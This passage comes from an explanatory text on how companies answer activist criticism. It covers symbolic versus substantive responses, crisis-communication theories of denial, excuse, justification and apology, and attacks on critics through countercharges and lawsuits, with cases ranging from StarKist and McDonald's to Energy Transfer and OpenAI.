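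The grouping may partly reflect what business a company is in. In the energy sector, Bams and colleagues classify Quanta Services, which builds infrastructure for renewable energy, as substantive and Chevron as symbolic, noting that it is mainly a conventional oil and gas company. Chevron may well deserve the label, but a contractor does not have an oil company's emissions to reduce.

Researchers also use the word "symbolic" in different ways. *Demand-driven Corporate Social Responsibility* (García Lara, Garcia Osma and colleagues, 2025) studied environmental disasters caused by individual companies, after which the public expected more responsible conduct from the whole industry. The affected companies' overall responsibility scores rose because they improved on diversity and human rights, but concerns about their environmental record did not diminish. García Lara and colleagues call that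 a symbolic response. Bams and colleagues would code a measured improvement in working conditions as substantive, whatever complaint had prompted it. García Lara and colleagues' usage is better for judging replies to activists, because the activists were complaining about a particular practice, though the improvements on diversity may still have been real.

### Finding vague promises with software

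Reading thousands of annual reports by hand is slow, so some researchers train a language model to do it. They label a sample of paragraphs, marking which ones make a commitment and which commitments are specific, and the model learns from these examples to label the rest. To take two invented examples, "We aspire to be a leader in sustainable packaging" is vague, while "By 2028 we will use 30% less plastic per bottle than in 2024" is specific. A company's score is the share of its commitments that are vague.

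In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), Julia Bingler and colleagues applied this method to the climate passages in large companies' annual reports, calling vague commitments "cheap talk". Companies that investors had singled out for discussions about climate change tended to use less cheap talk, while those that voluntarily supported a climate-disclosure scheme tended to use more. Emissions also tended to grow faster at companies with more cheap talk.

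That link to emissions matters because the software alone analyzes only the wording of reports, which doesn't show whether a company keeps its promises, however precise or vague they are. If investors began to rely on such scores, companies could also raise them by promising specific dates and percentages they didn't intend to meet.

### What changes under pressure

The simplest evidence that pressure changes conduct is that about a quarter of prominent boycotts win a concession. Activists seem more likely to influence a company when they attract media attention, a point for which Marquis and Toffel cite King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). But a concession is often only a promise when the newspapers report it. Anyone counting from press reports would have recorded Bumble Bee's pledge as a win in April 1990, months before Earth Island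 accused the company of breaking it. They would also miss a company that dropped a practice without announcing it.

García Lara and colleagues' comparison of costs suggests why companies might prefer symbolic replies. Substantive measures cost more and reduced profit margins, but they kept funds with environmental and social criteria from selling the companies' shares and improved long-term credit ratings. Symbolic measures brought some of the same benefits for less money. A manager who cared only about profit would often choose symbolic measures, at least while investors could not distinguish them from substantive ones.

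Shareholder proposals, which are requests from investors that can go to a vote at a company's annual meeting, make it easier to study how companies respond because they leave a record of who asked for what. In the United States an investor could file one with as little as $2,000 of stock, so campaigners and churches used them, as did pension funds. Parthiban David, Matt Bloom and Amy Hillman, in *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance* (2007), found that managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and an urgent claim. But they also found that more activism was followed by worse social performance. They suggest that resisting the activists used up resources that managers could have put into improvements. Activists may also have picked companies whose record was already getting worse, which would produce the same pattern.

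Bams and colleagues asked, more narrowly, whether it matters if the demands on a company are concentrated or scattered. They measured scatter as 1 minus the sum of the squares of each issue's share of the proposals. If a company receives two proposals on labour rights, one on carbon emissions and one on animal welfare, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and the scatter is 1 − (4 + 1 + 1)/16 = 0.625. If all four concern labour rights, the scatter is zero. They made the same calculation for the kinds of groups that filed the proposals.

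On average, 42.8% of the companies were in the substantive group. When demands were one standard deviation more scattered across issues, the share a year later was 7.7 percentage points lower, which would put it at about 35%. For scatter across kinds of groups, the drop was 7.5 points. Companies facing scattered demands were also more likely to adopt policies, from about 3% more likely for health and safety to 12% for carbon emissions. Yet they had more workplace accidents and higher emissions of some air pollutants. When different groups joined forces on a proposal, companies were 9 to 10.5 points more likely to be in the substantive group. Bams and colleagues reason that companies don't have enough managers or money to meet every demand at once, so a company that might have dealt properly with one issue writes a policy on each of five.

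A company with a single proposal always scores zero on this measure. Companies with scattered demands therefore also have more demands, and the main model does not control for the number of proposals. Bams and colleagues tried to rule out that badly run companies simply attract a wider range of complaints by using campaigns in which an activist sends nearly identical proposals to many companies, whatever their records. The results held up, but each campaign also increases the number of proposals a company receives, so this test cannot separate the effect of scattered demands from the effect of more demands. Every company in the analysis had received at least one proposal, so the study does not show whether companies under pressure do better or worse than companies left alone.

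Other research is more encouraging. Marquis and Toffel cite several studies in which environmental activism led to better environmental performance. They also note that large clothing companies adopted codes of conduct and programmes to monitor compliance when activists threatened to link them with sweatshops. A monitoring programme is more than a statement, but it may not improve conditions in the factories, just as increased reporting on waste did not reduce hazardous waste in Brendel and colleagues' study.

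### Four questions to ask of a single reply

None of these methods is much use to a reader looking at one announcement on the day it appears. Four questions can help.

A company can respond to criticism without addressing the complaint. If activists object to a company's pollution and the company announces a scholarship fund, the scholarships may do good, but the pollution continues. A response can also be on the same subject as the complaint and still not address it. Some manufacturers have put pink ribbons, a sign of support for breast cancer research, on products that critics say cause the disease.

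A change that a company had already planned, such as a plant upgrade in last year's budget, is not a response to this year's boycott. The best evidence of an earlier plan is in budgets, board minutes and regulatory filings from before the complaint, although outsiders can rarely see the first two. An earlier plan makes the announcement less likely to be a stunt, but it also means the critics have not changed what the company does.

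A costly signal is an act that is believable because a company without the claimed commitment would find it too expensive. The company has to actually bear the cost, and the cost has to be large enough to matter to that company. Announcing a share buyback, for example, costs almost nothing until the company buys the shares. A costly response is evidence of commitment, but it doesn't show that the response had any effect. An inexpensive response can also settle a complaint completely, as Burger King could have done with the string teachers by withdrawing one commercial.

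To verify that a company has done what it claims, somebody independent needs access to the relevant facts and a reason to report a failure. Marquis and Toffel recommend independent checks on environmental reports, especially for the kinds of companies whose disclosures tend to be symbolic.

StarKist's two main replies to the dolphin campaign look quite different when compared in this way.

| Question | Funding research to save dolphins | Refusing tuna caught with dolphins |
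|---|---|---|
| Does it address the complaint? | Partly: it concerned dolphins, but StarKist went on buying the same fish | Yes |
| Was it already planned? | Under consideration since the start of the year, according to the spokesman | Apparently not: StarKist kept buying the fish for two years after the boycott began |
| What did it cost? | The spokesman would not say | Dearer tuna, and the risk of a shortage |
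| Can an outsider verify it? | Hardly, without knowing the amount | To a large extent, through observers on the boats |

How much each answer matters depends on what the reader is trying to decide. Someone deciding whether to end a boycott will care most about whether the reply addresses the complaint and whether anyone can check it. The cost and the company's earlier plans matter more for judging its motives.

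### Policies that bind later, and costly ones that fail

Some critics object that the line between symbolic and substantive replies is too sharp. A policy that changes nothing this year may change something later. Employees can quote it to their managers and activists to the press, and a new executive may take it seriously. Responsibility reports and board committees sometimes come to bind companies in this way. Bams and colleagues looked at companies' performance one year after the proposals, so if a safety programme needed three years to reduce accidents, they could easily have classed it as symbolic.

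They admit that programmes of this kind are hard to classify, because training staff or setting up a safety team is something a company does, not just something it says. They coded such actions as symbolic anyway, because their data already included the results the actions were meant to produce. They also found that on several subjects, including health and safety and water use, companies' reported actions tracked their policies more closely than they tracked their results. This supports the coding, but one would expect the same pattern if the programmes were genuine and did not work.

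Westphal and Zajac's research suggests that a policy does not become binding merely because time passes. Incentive plans that companies left unused at the start stayed unused. Companies seem more likely to follow through when someone has the power to insist. Independent boards had that power, and their companies were more likely to carry out buybacks. Activists have less power than a board, but a published policy gives them a commitment to hold the company to.

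The distinction is also hard to apply to expensive policies that a company carries out faithfully but that still fail. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell use the term means–ends decoupling for cases where the practice matches the policy but does not achieve its purpose. If foreign boats had gone on netting as many dolphins, as August Felando feared, StarKist would have kept its promise without making dolphins any better off.

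It therefore helps to record separately what the company promised, what it did, and what happened as a result. Suppose one factory owner promises safety training and never provides it, while another trains every worker and has just as many accidents. Coding by results alone would put the two in the same group. But more pressure might get the first owner to start the training, while the second needs to find out why the training isn't working.

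## Denial, excuse, justification and apology

None of the press releases that McDonnell and King found after boycotts mentioned the boycott. When a company does answer its critics, researchers call its explanation of the conduct they object to an account. Since the 1960s they have sorted accounts into types and tried to find out which ones protect a reputation. Most of their advice is based on accidents and scandals, where everyone agrees that something went wrong. It fits activist campaigns less well, because the company often thinks it did nothing wrong.

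### What each account concedes

Anyone who accuses a company claims that something happened, that the company was responsible, and that it was wrong. The four main accounts differ in which of these claims the company accepts. Suppose activists accuse a supermarket chain of pouring bleach over the unsold food in its bins so that nobody can eat it.

| Account | Did it happen? | Was the company responsible? | Was it wrong? | The supermarket's reply |
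|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | No | No | Left open | "Our shops have never put bleach on food." |
| Excuse | Yes | Not fully | Yes | "Night staff misread an instruction about cleaning the bins, and it should not have happened." |
| Justification | Yes | Yes | No | "We bleach discarded food because it could poison anyone who ate it." |
| Apology | Yes | Yes | Yes | "We ruined food that people could have eaten. That was wrong, and we are sorry." |

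A company can also deny its part in an event that did happen, for example by saying that an intruder poured the bleach.

A critic would need to answer each of the first three replies differently. A photograph of an employee holding the bottle would refute the denial, and a written order from head office would refute the excuse. Neither would undermine the justification, because the company has already admitted what they show. The critic would have to argue that a locked bin would protect people just as well, or that hungry people should be free to take the risk.

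Real replies often don't fit these categories neatly. When StarKist's owners pointed out that dolphin deaths were falling, they accepted that dolphins were dying but argued that the problem was smaller than it looked. That comes closest to a justification. Bumble Bee, accused of breaking its pledge, simply denied it.

### From everyday excuses to corporate image repair

The sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, based their distinction between excuses and justifications on how people talk to one another. A soldier who has killed in combat can justify it by saying that the dead were enemies who deserved to die, or excuse it by agreeing that killing is wrong but saying that he was following orders. Scott and Lyman describe four common excuses: it was an accident, the person lacked knowledge or free will, the body's urges were to blame (an excuse of little use to companies), or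 somebody else's behaviour was to blame.

They also explain why calling something an accident becomes less effective with repetition. People accept this excuse because accidents don't often happen to the same person. Someone who keeps having the same accident becomes known as clumsy, and an excuse that nobody can check, such as heavy traffic, becomes less convincing with repeated use. Later researchers found much the same with companies.

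Scott and Lyman's two types include neither denial nor apology. The communication scholar William Benoit added both in his image repair theory, a catalogue of 14 replies, in five groups, that a person or organisation can give when under attack. In *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, Benoit (1997) writes that an attack succeeds only if the audience holds the company responsible for an act and finds the act offensive. The audience's beliefs matter more than what happened, so an innocent company may still need to reply.

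| Group | What the company does | Benoit's example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rejects the charge, or blames someone else | Coca-Cola called Pepsi's charges about its prices "absolutely false" |
| Evading responsibility | Pleads provocation, lack of information or control, accident, or good intentions | Sears called mistakes in its car repairs "inadvertent" |
| Reducing offensiveness | Makes the act look less bad, or the company better | Sears described unneeded repairs as preventive maintenance |
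| Corrective action | Promises to repair the damage or prevent a repeat | After a telephone breakdown, AT&T promised to spend billions on reliability |
| Mortification | Admits fault and asks forgiveness | AT&T's chairman apologised to everyone affected |

Evading responsibility means making excuses, and mortification means apologising. Reducing offensiveness is broader than justification, because it includes attacking the accuser, compensating victims and praising the company's virtues, none of which explains why the act was acceptable. Attacking the accuser is often an indirect way of denying the charge. Corrective action is a promise about conduct, which AT&T could have kept or broken.

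Authors also draw the line between denial and excuse differently. Scott and Lyman count blaming someone else as an excuse, while Benoit counts it as a denial. Benoit's example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill suggests that the right category depends on who is blamed. Exxon blamed the ship's captain, but it had hired him and put him in charge of the ship, so it would have shared the responsibility even if the public had accepted its story.

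Benoit thinks a company at fault should probably admit it immediately, because a false denial damages its credibility if the truth comes out. He thinks AT&T probably helped itself by accepting responsibility after first trying to shift the blame. But AT&T also apologised and promised to improve its network, so we can't tell from the case which of these helped. He concludes that Exxon could do little after the oil spill except wait for most consumers to forget. Benoit (2000) came to prefer "repair" to his earlier term "restoration", because a company may have to settle for patching its image.

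### Matching the reply to the blame

Timothy Coombs, another communication scholar, developed situational crisis communication theory to give managers rules for choosing among the replies in such a catalogue. The theory starts from a finding in psychology that people look for someone or something to blame when a bad event surprises them. If they blame the company, they become angry, think less of it and may stop buying from it. Coombs therefore recommends that the company accept more responsibility in its reply when the public holds it more responsible.

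Coombs argues in *Crisis Management and Communications* that a company should put victims before its reputation. It should tell anyone in danger how to stay safe, express sympathy to anyone harmed, and tell them what it is doing to correct the problem. In some crises, the company doesn't need to do anything more.

The manager then works out how responsible people will hold the company. Coombs and Sherry Holladay asked people to judge common kinds of crisis and found that the crises fell into three groups. People hardly blame a company for a natural disaster, a false rumour or a stranger's tampering with its products, and they blame it a little when equipment fails. They blame it heavily when an employee's mistake causes an accident, or when managers knowingly break the law or put people at risk. The manager should go by how the press and the public describe the event, even if the engineers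 would describe it differently.

A similar past crisis, or a reputation for treating people badly, then moves the company up one level of blame. In one of Coombs and Holladay's experiments, participants held a company with a bad reputation much more responsible than one with a neutral or good reputation.

The manager only then chooses whether to deny any connection with the crisis, diminish it with an excuse or justification, or rebuild the company's reputation with compensation or an apology. The following recommendations leave out denial, which is discussed later.

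| How people see the event | No similar crisis, no bad reputation | Similar crisis before, or a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| The company was a victim | Safety information and sympathy only | Add an excuse or justification |
| It was an accident | Add an excuse or justification | Add compensation or an apology |
| The company could have prevented it | Add compensation or an apology | Add compensation or an apology |

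Suppose a supermarket freezer breaks down and some customers fall mildly ill from spoiled fish. The chain should warn people not to eat the fish, express sympathy and explain that the equipment failed. If another of its freezers failed last year, the same explanation will sound like a poor excuse, and the chain should offer compensation or apologise. It should also do so if an employee unplugged the freezer by mistake, even if it has had no earlier failures. Coombs adds that a company should compensate victims of serious harm, whatever the cause.

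In Coombs and Holladay's experiments, a full apology for an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an excuse offered with sympathy, and an apology costs more. An apology can also backfire, because people may conclude that the accident was worse than they had thought.

### Where announcing good deeds fits

Benoit calls it bolstering when a company tries to strengthen people's good feelings towards it to offset the bad ones. Prosocial claims fit this description. Coombs divides bolstering into several tactics, including reminding people of the company's past good works and praising them for their help. He recommends adding it to other replies rather than using it alone.

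The boycotted companies in McDonnell and King's study may have followed this advice, since a company that announced a donation could also have answered the charge in a newspaper interview.

But McDonnell and King's reasoning conflicts with Coombs's. They argue that answering an accusation gives it credence, whereas he warns that a company that says nothing lets other people tell the story. Both may be right about the cases they had in mind. After a factory explosion, everyone nearby already knows what happened, and the company's account can only add to what they know. A boycott usually gets far less attention, so a public defence may spread the complaint.

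Bolstering is popular, but Ham and Kim (2019) noted in *The Role of CSR in Crises* that few studies had examined how consumers judge a company that answers a crisis by talking about its social responsibility.

### When the parties disagree about right and wrong

Nobody thinks it is good to sell spoiled fish, so when a freezer breaks, the company and its customers argue, if at all, about whose fault it was, and an excuse can settle the matter. An activist campaign is different. In the bleach case, the supermarket may have chosen the practice deliberately and defended it openly. Offering an excuse would mean agreeing that the practice was wrong, so the company has to justify the practice or give it up.

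*Public accounts*, a study of letters to newspapers, found that people defending sports teams' use of Native American symbols mostly offered justifications instead of excuses. They denied that the symbols hurt anyone, claimed that the symbols did some good, appealed to authority or rejected the challenge itself. The letter writers were members of the public, not company spokespersons, but they faced the same problem of defending a practice that everybody could see.

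Coombs calls a public claim that a company's current practices are irresponsible a "challenge". He groups challenges with accidents, as events for which people attribute little responsibility to the company. This is awkward, because a company is plainly responsible for a practice it has chosen. The grouping makes more sense if many onlookers don't see anything to blame the company for, but the activists argue that they should.

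Coombs's advice about denial has a similar difficulty. In his general guide he reserves denial for rumours and challenges. A company can answer a rumour by denying the alleged fact, as Procter & Gamble did when it denied that its air freshener Febreze was dangerous to dogs and cats and published expert testimony in support. In a challenge, though, the company usually did what the activists say it did, and can only deny that it was immoral, which is a justification. Coombs is stricter in *State of Crisis Communication*, where he recommends denial only against false information. He writes that a company should avoid denial if there is any chance that it bears some responsibility, because a false denial may become a second crisis.

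#### The paracrisis

Social media made challenges more common and more visible. Managers once dealt with possible crises privately, but a complaint on social media forces them to do so in public. Coombs and Holladay (2012), in *The Paracrisis*, named this situation a paracrisis, from "para" meaning "like". They defined it as "a publicly visible crisis threat that charges an organization with irresponsible or unethical behavior". A paracrisis looks like a crisis and the company has to act, but Coombs and Holladay see no need to convene the crisis team that would handle an explosion.

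Coombs later widened the word to cover angry customers and a company's own tasteless posts. Both are easier to deal with than challenges. When the clothing company American Apparel celebrated the Fourth of July with a picture that turned out to show the space shuttle *Challenger* exploding, nobody defended the choice. The company only had to acknowledge the mistake and promise not to repeat it.

Challenges have no such standard answer, because people hold opposing moral views. Coombs contrasts two companies that faced strong opposition on social media. A maker of graham crackers defended its commercial featuring a same-sex couple, while the clothing retailer H&M agreed to remove certain hazardous chemicals from its supply chain. He suggests that managers take a challenge more seriously if newspapers pick it up, if hostile comments keep increasing or spread to other platforms, or if the campaigners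 have forced other companies to change. He calls these only rough markers. They measure how much trouble the activists can cause rather than whether the activists are right.

*Understanding Paracrisis Communication* (Chen, 2019) classifies 143 paracrises from 2014 to 2017 and the companies' replies to them. Chen warns that replies designed for a full crisis may not suit the risk of one. For instance, if the supermarket answered a dozen complaints about its bins with a televised apology, it might turn the complaints into national news.

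According to the same research, a company suffers less damage when it reports bad news about itself before anyone else does, a tactic called stealing thunder. In an experiment by Claeys and Cauberghe that Coombs describes, the company's choice of reply made no difference to its reputation if it had disclosed the problem first. Companies facing activist campaigns can rarely use this tactic, because the activists have usually announced the problem already.

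### Which accounts work

The management scholar Kimberly Elsbach tested accounts in a setting closer to an activist campaign. In 1994 she published three linked studies of how spokespersons for the California cattle industry defended it after controversies. The first examined how they constructed their accounts. A spokesperson either acknowledged or denied the problem, then cited either institutional facts, about practices that society widely accepts as proper, or technical facts, about how the work is done and how well it performs. For example, a hypothetical rancher accused by critics of mistreating calves might reply that government vets inspect the herd (institutional) or that the calves gain weight quickly (technical).

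In the second and third studies, Elsbach examined how well these accounts protected the industry's legitimacy, or people's sense that it was acting properly. Acknowledgements worked better than denials, and institutional facts worked better than technical ones. Accounts that combined an acknowledgement with an institutional fact worked better than those with only one of the two. The rancher's best reply would therefore be, "Yes, some people are worried about the calves, and that's why government vets inspect them." The results seemed to depend on how people saw the controversy, how much they knew about the subject and what kind of reply they expected.

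An acknowledgement in this sense differs from an apology, because the rancher can admit that there is a problem and still defend the way he treats his animals. Elsbach's findings also help explain why companies adopt policies they don't carry out. If people find it reassuring that inspections take place, the industry benefits from mentioning them even when they achieve little.

The evidence for Coombs's rules is weaker than the table suggests. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016), a meta-analysis, statistically combined the results of earlier studies to estimate how strongly blame affects a company's reputation and how much a company protects its reputation by matching its reply to the blame. The protection was rather limited. Coombs responded in *Reflections on a meta-analysis* that every theory has limits and that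 the results helped to show where his theory applied. He also urged researchers to study outcomes other than reputation. His answer is reasonable, but managers still have less reason to follow the table closely.

The results of individual experiments don't always match the rules either. *Prescribing versus describing* compared Benoit's five groups of replies in a single crisis over a harmful product. Reducing offensiveness gave the company a better reputation than denial, excuses, corrective action or apology. Coombs would have recommended compensation or an apology if human error had made the product harmful. Reducing offensiveness covers six replies, from playing down the damage to compensating victims, so the result depends heavily on which of them participants read.

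#### The trouble with invented companies

Much of this research relies on vignettes, short descriptions of a crisis that participants read before rating the company. *Narratives as viable crisis response strategies* instead showed participants a news interview with the spokesperson of a company caught in a scandal. Answers that stayed on the subject, whether or not they took the form of a story, reduced the blame participants placed on the company.

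Participants in such studies spend a few minutes on a company and usually hear only its side, whereas StarKist's critics kept replying to it for two years. Denial especially can look much more effective in an experiment than it would be in practice, because no journalist later produces a document that disproves it. Coombs makes a related criticism of studies in which denial outperforms sympathy for victims. He argues that managers can't choose freely between the two, because the choice depends on whether the company was responsible.

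Experimenters can reply that case studies have a worse problem, which is that they can't isolate the effect of a company's reply. Exxon's reputation suffered after the oil spill, but nobody can test whether a better press release would have helped. If researchers randomly assign people to read different replies, they can at least attribute any difference in the ratings to the replies. Vignettes are therefore a fair test of first impressions, but researchers need to study real audiences to learn how an account fares over a long campaign.

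### The legal risk of apologising

Another reason for managers to avoid apologies is that victims may use them in court. Benoit accepts that an apology may invite lawsuits, and says a company must decide whether protecting its image matters more than avoiding them. According to Coombs, lawyers may try to treat even an expression of concern as an admission of guilt.

Expressing sympathy alone is less risky for a company than it sounds. In 1999 the legal scholar Jonathan Cohen noted that California, Massachusetts and Florida had laws to stop people using expressions of concern as evidence in court. He also found signs in court cases that companies faced fewer claims and smaller demands for damages when they expressed concern early. But companies chose whether to express concern, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of company or accident involved.

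An apology differs from an expression of sympathy in that it accepts blame. A supermarket that says it is sorry customers fell ill has not said who was at fault. If it says it is sorry for selling them bad fish, it has admitted fault, and a law that protects only expressions of concern might not cover the statement. Lawyers therefore tend to prefer expressions of sympathy, but these are less satisfying to hear and may lose their effect as more companies use them.

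A company that has called a practice wrong can hardly continue it. In a dispute with activists, this may worry the company more than a lawsuit, since the practice they object to is often legal. A company can avoid calling the practice wrong by conceding without apologising. When StarKist stopped buying tuna caught with dolphins, its owners cited consumers' concern for the environment, which did not require them to say that buying it had been wrong.

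## Attacking the accuser

A company can attack its critics instead of explaining its conduct. It can question their motives or funding, accuse them of something in return, take legal action, or fund groups that campaign for the other side. Legal action harms critics the most, but it can also draw wider attention to their complaint.

### How an attack works

Most people can't check an accusation for themselves, so they rely partly on who is making it. In an invented example, a newspaper reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a factory is poisoning a river. She believes that a certain campaigner would accuse the factory 80% of the time if it were guilty and 20% of the time if it were innocent. When the campaigner does accuse it, she should raise her estimate to 63%:

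(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

The factory then tells her that a competitor pays the campaigner. She now thinks he would accuse an innocent factory 70% of the time, and her estimate falls to 33%, although the factory has told her nothing about the river. She is still no surer of its innocence than she was before the campaigner spoke. Discrediting a critic can only cancel the weight of the critic's word, so it doesn't weaken the evidence from a water sample that any laboratory can test.

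An attack also gives reporters something else to write about, such as the campaigner's bank account. It can force the campaigner to hire a lawyer or search through years of email, which leaves less time to campaign and may lead others to keep quiet. In Baron and Diermeier's model, discrediting a critic reduces the harm the present campaign can do, and imposing such burdens on critics may also prevent the next campaign.

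### Questioning motives and funding

In 2025 several small advocacy groups opposed plans by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to adopt a for-profit structure. OpenAI suspected that competitors were funding them, in particular Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and owned a rival developer, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, and that their backers might hold stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars.

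The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* describes one of the clues behind the allegation. The chair of a group called CANI lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC, and Musk runs the carmaker Tesla. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. The groups denied any ties to Musk or to Meta, another competitor. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, one of the groups, called the suggestion "false and a distraction".

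Asking who paid for the campaign was reasonable, because a group secretly funded by a competitor would deserve less trust. But such questions can hurt a critic even when the answer is innocent, because many people hear only the suspicion.

### Making a countercharge

On 20 January 2026 Musk wrote on X, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT," in response to a post by an influencer, DogeDesigner, that linked the chatbot to several deaths. Forbes could not verify the influencer's figures, according to a copy of its story on MEXC. But Firstpost's *‘Don’t let your loved ones use ChatGPT’* (2026) notes that two lawsuits accused ChatGPT of harming vulnerable people.

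Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his reply by pointing out that Musk sometimes called ChatGPT too restrictive and now called it too relaxed. He wrote that almost a billion people used it, some of them in fragile mental states, and that these "tragic and complicated situations" deserved respect. He also argued that very strict safeguards would make the product less useful to everyone else, as Storyboard18 reported.

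Then he criticized Musk's own products. "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot," he wrote, referring to Tesla's driver-assistance system. He said he had ridden in a car using it once and thought it was far from safe. He added that he wouldn't "even start on some of the Grok decisions". Grok, xAI's chatbot, was being criticized for producing sexual images of people without their consent.

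A countercharge like this encourages the audience to compare two companies instead of judging one. Even if it is true, it doesn't answer the original complaint, because deaths in Teslas don't affect how safe ChatGPT is. It also turns the complaint into a quarrel, and Asianet Newsable called the exchange a "public spat".

OpenAI has also made more formal countercharges, to authorities with the power to test them. Musk offered $97.4 billion for the company in February 2025. In a court filing that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to restrain him. A year later it urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

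### Taking critics to court

#### McDonald's and the leaflet

In 1986 London Greenpeace, a small group with no connection to the international organisation, began handing out a leaflet called *What's wrong with McDonald's?* It accused the company of destroying rainforest, selling unhealthy food, exploiting children through advertising, treating animals cruelly and paying badly. McDonald's sent private investigators to the group's meetings and in 1990 sued five activists for libel. Three apologised, but Helen Steel, a part-time bar worker, and Dave Morris, a former postman, refused.

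English law required the defendants to prove that the leaflet's claims were true, and the state did not offer legal aid in libel cases. They mostly represented themselves, with some free help from lawyers, in a trial that lasted 313 court days. In 1997 the judge found several of the claims false and awarded McDonald's £60,000, which an appeal court later reduced. But he also found that McDonald's exploited children in its advertising, was responsible for cruelty to some of the animals it used, and helped keep wages low in British catering.

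In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that the lack of legal aid had denied the two activists a fair hearing and violated their freedom of expression. The court objected to how unequal the two sides were, but it did not say that companies should be unable to sue their critics.

#### Energy Transfer and Greenpeace

The pipeline company Energy Transfer has had far more success against the larger Greenpeace. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people joined the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe in protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline, which crosses the Missouri River upstream of the tribe's reservation. Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace in federal court, which dismissed the case, and then in North Dakota state court in 2019.

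Energy Transfer's lawyer, Trey Cox, called Greenpeace "master manipulators" and accused it of paying and training protesters and sending lockboxes they could use to attach themselves to equipment. According to WTOP News' *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026), the Greenpeace organisations replied that they had little or no involvement. In March 2025 a jury found them liable for conspiracy, defamation and other wrongs, and awarded Energy Transfer about $667 million.

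Judge James Gion reduced the award to $345 million and entered final judgment in February 2026. According to News From The States, he also ordered 11% interest from the date of the verdict, or about $38 million a year. Greenpeace USA has reported assets far smaller than the judgment.

Greenpeace asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that the jury pool was biased because local people had bad memories of the protests and depended on the energy industry. Gion refused on 2 November 2026. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports that he relied on every juror's oath to be impartial and thought the state's Supreme Court should deal with the alleged legal errors. Greenpeace (2026) announced the same day that it would appeal to that court.

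#### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also use a lawsuit against one opponent to demand documents from another. During its litigation with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed non-profit critics including Encode, which had three full-time employees. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It was also campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies.

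Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that as he and his wife sat down to dinner, a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He told the full story only after the governor had signed the bill, and he accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext "to intimidate their critics".

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different account. He wrote that Encode had taken Musk's side in a lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a routine step, said the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. He also published all nine requests and invited people to judge them. *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post by thezvi that is very hostile to the company, reproduces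 them.

| What OpenAI asked for | Does it fit the stated reason? |
|---|---|
| Musk's part in founding or funding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination about OpenAI with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute | Mostly, though the institute is a non-profit |
| Musk's involvement in an open letter criticising OpenAI | Yes |
| Bids to buy OpenAI | Yes, since Musk had made one |
| Every funder, with amounts and dates | Partly: it would expose a competitor's money, but also everyone else's |
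| Everything about OpenAI's governance and structure | Only loosely |
| Everything about SB 53 | Only loosely: it includes Musk's involvement but much else besides |

Kwon answered that lawyers usually ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. That is common practice, but negotiating costs a three-person group much more, relative to its means, than it costs OpenAI.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, received a similar demand in Oklahoma, although he said neither he nor his group had taken part in the Musk case. He said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had spoken to about the restructuring. If it had asked only whether Musk funded him, he said, he would have answered "man I wish". Kwon replied that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's position.

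Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was mainly concerned with the bill and suggests that campaigning against the restructuring was enough to get a subpoena. The requests were clearly broader than OpenAI's stated reason required, but their breadth alone doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, since lawyers also make overly broad requests out of habit.

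OpenAI learned little from the exercise. Calvin's lawyers objected to handing over private messages and, he says, never got a reply. Kwon complained that most of the company's questions were still unanswered. A magistrate judge had also blocked OpenAI in August 2025 from seeking further evidence, for the time being, about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

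### Paying for the other side

A company or its leaders can also fund groups that oppose the critics. In 2025, technology investors and AI firms backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). It soon raised more than $100 million. The Decoder presents it as part of OpenAI's growing political influence, but the link is the company's president, Greg Brockman, who donated as an individual.

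Most of this is ordinary politics, and the critics also lobby. It becomes an attack on the accuser when the group tries to discredit or defeat particular people. Leading the Future warned of a "vast force" trying to slow down AI, but one of the organisations OpenAI had been investigating had three employees. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

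A company benefits from having somebody else deliver its message. Super PACs must disclose their donors, so a determined voter can find out who paid, but some other American political groups don't have to. OpenAI asked Encode about its funding, and critics can just as fairly ask those groups about theirs.

### How audiences judge the attacks

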